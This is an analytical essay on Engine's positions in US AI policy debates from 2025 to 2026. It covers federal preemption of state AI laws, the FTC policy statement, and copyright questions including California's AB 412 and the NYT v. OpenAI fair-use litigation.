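In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. A week later, on 21 May, one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation. Engine's letter for the hearing, written the day before, appears in the committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025).

Engine urged Congress not to copy the EU's AI Act and warned that states were adopting parts of it. It then thanked the subcommittee for recognising, "including through recently advanced legislation", that startups need AI rules set at the national level. That legislation was almost certainly the moratorium, so Engine was welcoming the proposal without naming it, asking for a ten-year ban or committing itself to the details. But the moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting national ones in their place.

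The same collection includes a more direct letter from the AI Salon, a separate group. More than 30 founders signed it, saying that a patchwork would "break startups" and that they supported a moratorium, which they hoped Congress would use to write national standards.

The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium the day after the hearing. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. House Republicans then considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), published in November by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. That attempt failed too. Engine later wrote that both attempts had turned even some previously open-minded members of Congress against preemption.

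### The executive order and the FTC

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the order as aiming for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this one told federal agencies to use their existing powers. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, to explain when a state law that makes developers alter an AI model's truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

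Under a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026, a company that follows certain state AI laws might be breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. For example, a state might require the maker of a hiring tool to correct for bias. The state can sue the company if it doesn't adjust the tool's rankings, but the FTC might call the adjusted rankings deceptive.

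Engine wanted state laws overridden, but it objected to this way of doing it. It argued in comments to the FTC that the statement treated state and federal duties as impossible to reconcile, which would put startups in an "untenable position" and work against national uniformity.

This is a good objection because a policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce the law, and state officials could keep enforcing their own laws until a court stopped them. In the meantime, a startup would have two conflicting duties where it previously had one. A large company could pay for a lawsuit to settle the question, but few startups could. Engine had made a similar point about privacy in an earlier letter, telling Congress that new FTC rules would only add another layer to the patchwork.

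### The case against preemption

Much of the opposition to the moratorium came from state officials and consumer groups. The National Association of Attorneys General, the National Conference of State Legislatures and Consumer Reports all sent material for the May 2025 hearing. Members of the committee's minority also submitted a news story about a lawsuit that blamed an AI chatbot for a teenager's suicide. Opponents mainly worried that Congress would remove protections people already had, or would soon need, and offer nothing in return.

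The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, disputed that state laws are a patchwork. It told the committee that the laws had "a surprising commonality" and mostly dealt with consumer protection, deepfakes and government use of AI. It wanted Congress to set minimum standards and let states add to them.

Engine's aims are hard to reconcile with that proposal. If federal law sets only a minimum, states can still pass differing, stricter laws, and startups have to follow each one. A single standard also requires a federal maximum, which would stop states from acting on new dangers that Congress hasn't addressed. The choice of whether to set a maximum depends on how quickly one expects Congress to respond.

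Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, expected Congress to be slow. At the hearing transcribed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. But she argued that banning state laws would give Congress even less reason to act, and pointed to the privacy bill that Republican leaders had dropped. Engine's own leading example, privacy, supports her argument. Engine was asking for a federal privacy law in early 2023, and the Chamber of Commerce was still asking for one in January 2026. Congress could easily have let a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws run out without passing rules of its own.

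Trahan didn't oppose preemption in every form. In June 2026 she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes it as a federal framework for governing AI. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

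The shorter period answers part of Trahan's earlier objection, because states would recover their powers if Congress let the provision expire. But a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) found that state leaders still feared losing the power to deal with the technology's worst effects.

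Engine's position had moved in the same direction. In March 2026, Engine still called strong preemption the "straightforward solution", but added that Congress would probably have to pair it with robust and balanced federal rules. Its letter the year before had set no such condition.

### What Engine supports

Engine would rely first on existing laws and agencies. It opposes creating a new AI regulator because it argues that large companies might capture such an agency and that existing agencies already have the expertise. In its commentary, Engine gives the example of a résumé tool that prefers lacrosse players named Jared, and says civil-rights enforcers should check whether high-risk tools account for biased training data.

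Existing discrimination law applies to such a tool, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software made the choice has little reason to complain. Unlike Engine's preference for acting after harm occurs, the notice requirements in state laws on automated decisions address that problem.

As in its SB 1047 letter, Engine wants rules on harmful uses of AI instead of on models. It welcomed a White House recommendation that states should not penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully, and said Colorado and other states had created this problem. This would help startups if it kept more models available to them. But many startups build products on other companies' models, so rules on uses would apply to them directly, while large developers would carry less of the burden. Engine's approach is therefore not always cheaper for a startup, particularly in hiring, lending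 or health.

Engine also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision while the government relaxes some of the usual rules. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to let AI companies opt out of certain rules, and Engine's *Senate considers next steps for AI policy* called the bill a promising start. A federal sandbox could save a startup money on federal rules, although applying would take time and legal help. It would not remove the differences between state laws.

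Engine supports public computing programmes besides CalCompute. Its *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* argues that they attract startups and help train local workers. Engine also liked the White House's suggestion that the government publish datasets ready for use in AI.

Obernolte and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act, which Engine endorsed in March 2026. The bill would only order a study of the difficulties AI startups face, including early funding, research tax credits, sales to larger companies and the effect of regulation. It would not give startups money or exempt them from anything, but it could still be useful, because a good study of regulatory costs would supply the evidence that Engine's argument about AI laws lacks.

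### Congress at the end of 2026

By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger federal bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft would give Engine the national standard it has asked for, but with the kind of control over models that Engine opposed in SB 1047.

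Engine's response to this draft is unclear. None of the headlines on Engine's news page up to 6 November mentions it, although posts on unresolved fights in Congress and on liability may discuss it. How much the draft would cost startups depends on which companies it covers. A duty limited to frontier developers would affect few startups directly, and overriding state laws could save many startups money.

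By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law broadly preempting state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January, while Trump remains president. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, had argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep differing AI laws after the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight of the industry.

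## Why does Engine oppose copyright duties on AI training?

Companies train AI models by copying huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Copying copyrighted work usually requires the owner's permission, but US law allows some copying without it as fair use. Engine wants courts to treat AI training as fair use. It opposes laws that would make developers pay for training material or tell owners what they used.

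Engine again objects to the cost. Its March 2025 post on copyright, *AI Essentials*, warns that the courts will determine "whether startups can afford to participate in the AI ecosystem at all". Google, Meta and Amazon, which fund Engine and develop large models, would also save money without these duties.

### What the courts have decided

A judge decides whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. Trial judges had ruled directly on AI training in only three cases by June 2026, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026).

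Developers did well in two of these cases. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. In Kadrey v. Meta, the authors lost because they offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would harm the market for their books. The judge added that authors with better evidence would often win.

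The third defendant, a small legal-research company called Ross Intelligence, lost. Westlaw, a legal database that Thomson Reuters owns, had refused to license material to Ross. Ross then bought legal memos that another company had built from Westlaw's case summaries. The judge decided this was not fair use because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. Ross appealed, but it had already shut down in early 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money.

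Ross is a good example for Engine because an established company refused it a licence, and the lawsuit put it out of business years before the court ruled. But few startups have faced such a suit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) shows 128 suits by 19 July, and ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026) points out that the defendants are almost all well-funded companies, because copyright owners mostly sue those who can pay.

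A lawsuit endangers a startup more than a large company. Federal law generally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, so even the minimum award for 1,400 works would be $1.05 million, enough to bankrupt a startup with $1 million in the bank. Engine's *Court risks setting precedent for staggering damages in AI copyright case* describes how Engine and several industry groups raised the problem of damages in the Anthropic case, where they objected to a ruling that let millions of authors sue together.

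### AB 412 and Engine's letter

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Democrat, introduced AB 412 in February 2025 to help copyright owners find out whether developers had used their works. The sponsors included SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the Concept Art Association. Engine wrote to the state Senate's privacy committee in June 2026 to oppose the bill.

The version then before the committee would have required developers to record every registered work they knew they had trained on, make reasonable efforts to identify any others, and record who owned each one, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Developers would also have had to help owners create digital fingerprints, which are short codes for comparing a work with the training data.

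Engine's *Startup News Digest 06/26/26* (2026) summarises the letter's objections. Developers collect training data from many sources and have no efficient way to pick out the registered works, and the Copyright Office offers no automated search of its registrations. Engine concluded that startups would face unreasonable record-keeping costs and "ruinous" legal liability.

These were reasonable objections to that version. The Copyright Office has an online catalogue, but a person looking up one title at a time can't check billions of documents. An industry coalition added that the records often don't show who owns a work today. The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that companies have used fingerprinting for 30 years and that any competent developer already documents its data. This reply better addresses how to find copies of a known work than how to find the owners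 of everything in a dataset.

Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the recording and fingerprinting duties at the committee's hearing on 8 June. More than two weeks later, Engine still wrote in its digest that the bill would make developers "identify, track, and record" copyrighted works and build an "impractical database". Engine had made a similar mistake with SB 1047, though this time the Senate Judiciary Committee also repeated the old description in its summary.

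The last version of the bill, in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), relied on requests from copyright owners. It required a developer to put a request form on its website. Within 30 days of a valid request, the developer had to search its training datasets and other relevant records for the owner's registered works, including slightly altered copies, and send the owner a list of what it found. It also had to keep the requests for as long as the model was in commercial use in California and for five years afterward.

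The amendments addressed Engine's point about the Copyright Office by requiring owners to supply the registration numbers themselves. They also removed most of the record-keeping. Developers could still have had trouble finding a photograph from its title and number, and they could not demand a copy good enough for training. They could probably have asked for a small image or a digital fingerprint, because the bill let them request other information they reasonably needed.

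Large developers would have had a harder time searching, because they have far more data and would have received more requests. A startup would have had less data to search, but also fewer people to do it.

AB 412 exempted models trained only on free public datasets, on works the developer owned or had licensed for training, or on no registered works at all. It also exempted non-commercial research models at universities and government bodies. It had no exemption for small companies, which is Engine's best startup-specific complaint about the bill.

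### How the penalties could mount

An owner who didn't receive the required information could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. Each day past the 30-day deadline was a separate violation. At first, a developer could owe money as soon as it was a day late. The Judiciary Committee's amendments then required owners to give 30 days' notice before suing, and a developer that fixed the problem in that time owed nothing.

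In the example below, each owner sends a request on day 0 and the developer receives notice of a lawsuit on day 31.

| Developer answers | Days late | One owner, text Engine opposed | One owner, last text | Ten owners, last text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Day 60 | 30 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Day 90 | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |

A $600,000 penalty is almost 11 months of spending for an average seed-stage startup, so Engine was right that the sums could be ruinous. But under the last version of the bill, a startup would have owed that much only if it had ignored both the request and the warning. A more realistic danger was a dispute over whether it had searched properly. The bill required a good-faith search, "reasonably calculated" to be accurate and complete, and a startup might have had to pay a lawyer to show that it had done one.

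The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which ended its chances of passing that session. It had passed the Assembly 45 to 16 in 2025 and the Judiciary Committee 12 to 0 in June, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*.

### Would fine-tuning have counted?

The bill would probably have treated many startups that fine-tune someone else's model as developers. It defined a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative model and uses it commercially in California or offers it to Californians for commercial use. It did not define substantial modification, but a court might have borrowed the definition in AB 2013, California's existing law on training data, which includes fine-tuning that materially changes how a model works. A startup that only wrote prompts for someone else's model would not have modified it.

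Craig Albright (2026), of the software trade group BSA, objected that companies customising models would have to answer questions about data they don't possess. The last text mostly avoided this problem by limiting the search to records the developer maintained. A startup that fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models would have had to search its own fine-tuning data, but not Meta's data.

The startup would still have needed the request form even if it had fine-tuned Llama only on its own documents. AB 412 exempted only models trained exclusively on the developer's own works, and Llama had been trained on other works too. The bill would have been a nuisance for the startup, but it would have been expensive only if the startup ignored requests.

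### Why owners want disclosure

Bauer-Kahan argued that owners can't exercise their rights without knowing who has used their works. AB 2013 requires only a general summary of training data, so an illustrator who wants to know whether a particular drawing was used has to sue. The Judiciary Committee noted that many artists can't afford to. To win, the illustrator may also have to show that the developer had access to the drawing, which is difficult if it was never widely published.

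The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed the bill. EFF (2026) told legislators that copyright owners face no significant barriers to suing, citing more than 100 lawsuits. Those suits show that media companies and organised groups of authors can sue, but they are little evidence that an illustrator working alone could. Bauer-Kahan had the better argument on this point, and the request process in the last version of the bill would have helped such people with fairly little burden.

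### Is licensing feasible?

Engine's larger worry is that courts or legislators will require a licence for every copyrighted work used in training. In its 2026 paper *AI & Copyright: The infeasibility of licensing and the impact on startups*, Engine argues that the debate focuses on a few famous developers, although the outcome will affect startups throughout the industry.

In *AI Essentials*, Engine argues that copyright duties on AI training would make startups pay high prices for licenses and negotiate from a weak position against large rights holders. Many could then fine-tune only on their own data, which new companies have little of. Engine also expects that large developers would pass their licensing costs on to startups that use their models, and that open-source developers would be less willing to release models and document their training.

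OpenAI's licensing deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth $250 million over five years. An essay in ProMarket argues that such deals create a "data moat" that smaller companies can't cross. At $50 million a year, the News Corp deal costs about 76 times an average seed-stage startup's total annual spending. But a startup fine-tuning a model for one industry would need much less material, so the deal is a poor estimate of what it would pay.

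Matthew Sag, a law professor, supports Engine's claim that licensing can't cover everything. He argues that deals are practical only with large content owners, not with the many people who own the rest of the content on the internet. He thinks a collective licensing scheme like those for music wouldn't solve this, because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output. He concludes that developers could not have trained the most advanced language models on licensed and public-domain works alone.

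But no company, including OpenAI, can afford to negotiate with every blogger. Only the parts of the argument about price and bargaining power are specific to startups, and the evidence for those is mixed.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, replies that small companies already buy licences. Its *AI Licensing Isn’t the Enemy of AI Innovation, It’s the Backbone* names Bria, Moonvalley, ProRata and Klay Vision. Michael Smith, an economist at Carnegie Mellon, says the number of licensing agreements grew from a handful in early 2023 to hundreds in 2026, according to the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI* (2026). Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* reports that more than a dozen companies now act as go-betweens in AI content licensing.

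These examples show that some startups can license what they need, especially if they make a specialised product, but not that a startup could license enough to train a general language model. Very few startups try to train one, so for most of them the important question is how much a licensing rule would raise the price of other companies' models. Engine's argument that costs would be passed on is plausible, but it needs an estimate of the increase.

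Even if licensing is too expensive, owners may still deserve payment. Sag himself says that infeasibility doesn't settle whether training is fair use. Austin's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* quotes a US judge who expects companies earning billions from these models to "figure out a way to compensate copyright holders". That is a good answer to OpenAI, but a less convincing one to a startup with only enough money for another year. Still, a photographer has no obvious duty to subsidise a company because it is small.

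### The OpenAI case

Engine has also filed an amicus brief in the combined copyright cases that the New York Times, book authors and others have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The main question before Judge Sidney Stein, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, is whether the companies' copying of articles and books for training was fair use. The book authors have asked him to rule without a trial that the copying was infringement (Authors Guild, 2026).

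Engine wants training to count as fair use, and it stresses in its brief that the ruling could affect startups even though the parties are mostly large companies. *AI Essentials* makes the legal argument that a model learns patterns from works and uses them to produce something new. Engine also argues that training is unlikely to harm the market for the originals, because developers sell access to tools and don't profit directly from distributing the output.

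The market argument is weak because a newspaper loses a reader whether a chatbot's maker charges for the answer or for a subscription. The Times argues that OpenAI's products compete with its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), while OpenAI cites studies finding that they don't replace it. The judge in the Meta case thought news articles might be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition.

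The Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI in September 2026 (Insurance Journal, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*, 2026). In October, unions for actors, writers and musicians filed a brief against OpenAI, accusing it of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people" (quoted in Copyhype, 2026). The last scheduled briefs were due on 6 November, and the court had not set a hearing date as of Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* (2026).

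If OpenAI wins, startups will face less legal risk when they train on material they can lawfully obtain, and the models they build on may stay cheaper. Startups still won't have a right to access paywalled archives, so OpenAI will keep its advantage from deals like the one with News Corp.

Some startups would lose from the ruling Engine wants. Bria and other companies that paid for licences would have to compete with rivals that paid nothing, and startups that broker licences would have less to sell. On this question, the interests of both groups are closer to those of the New York Times than to Engine's.
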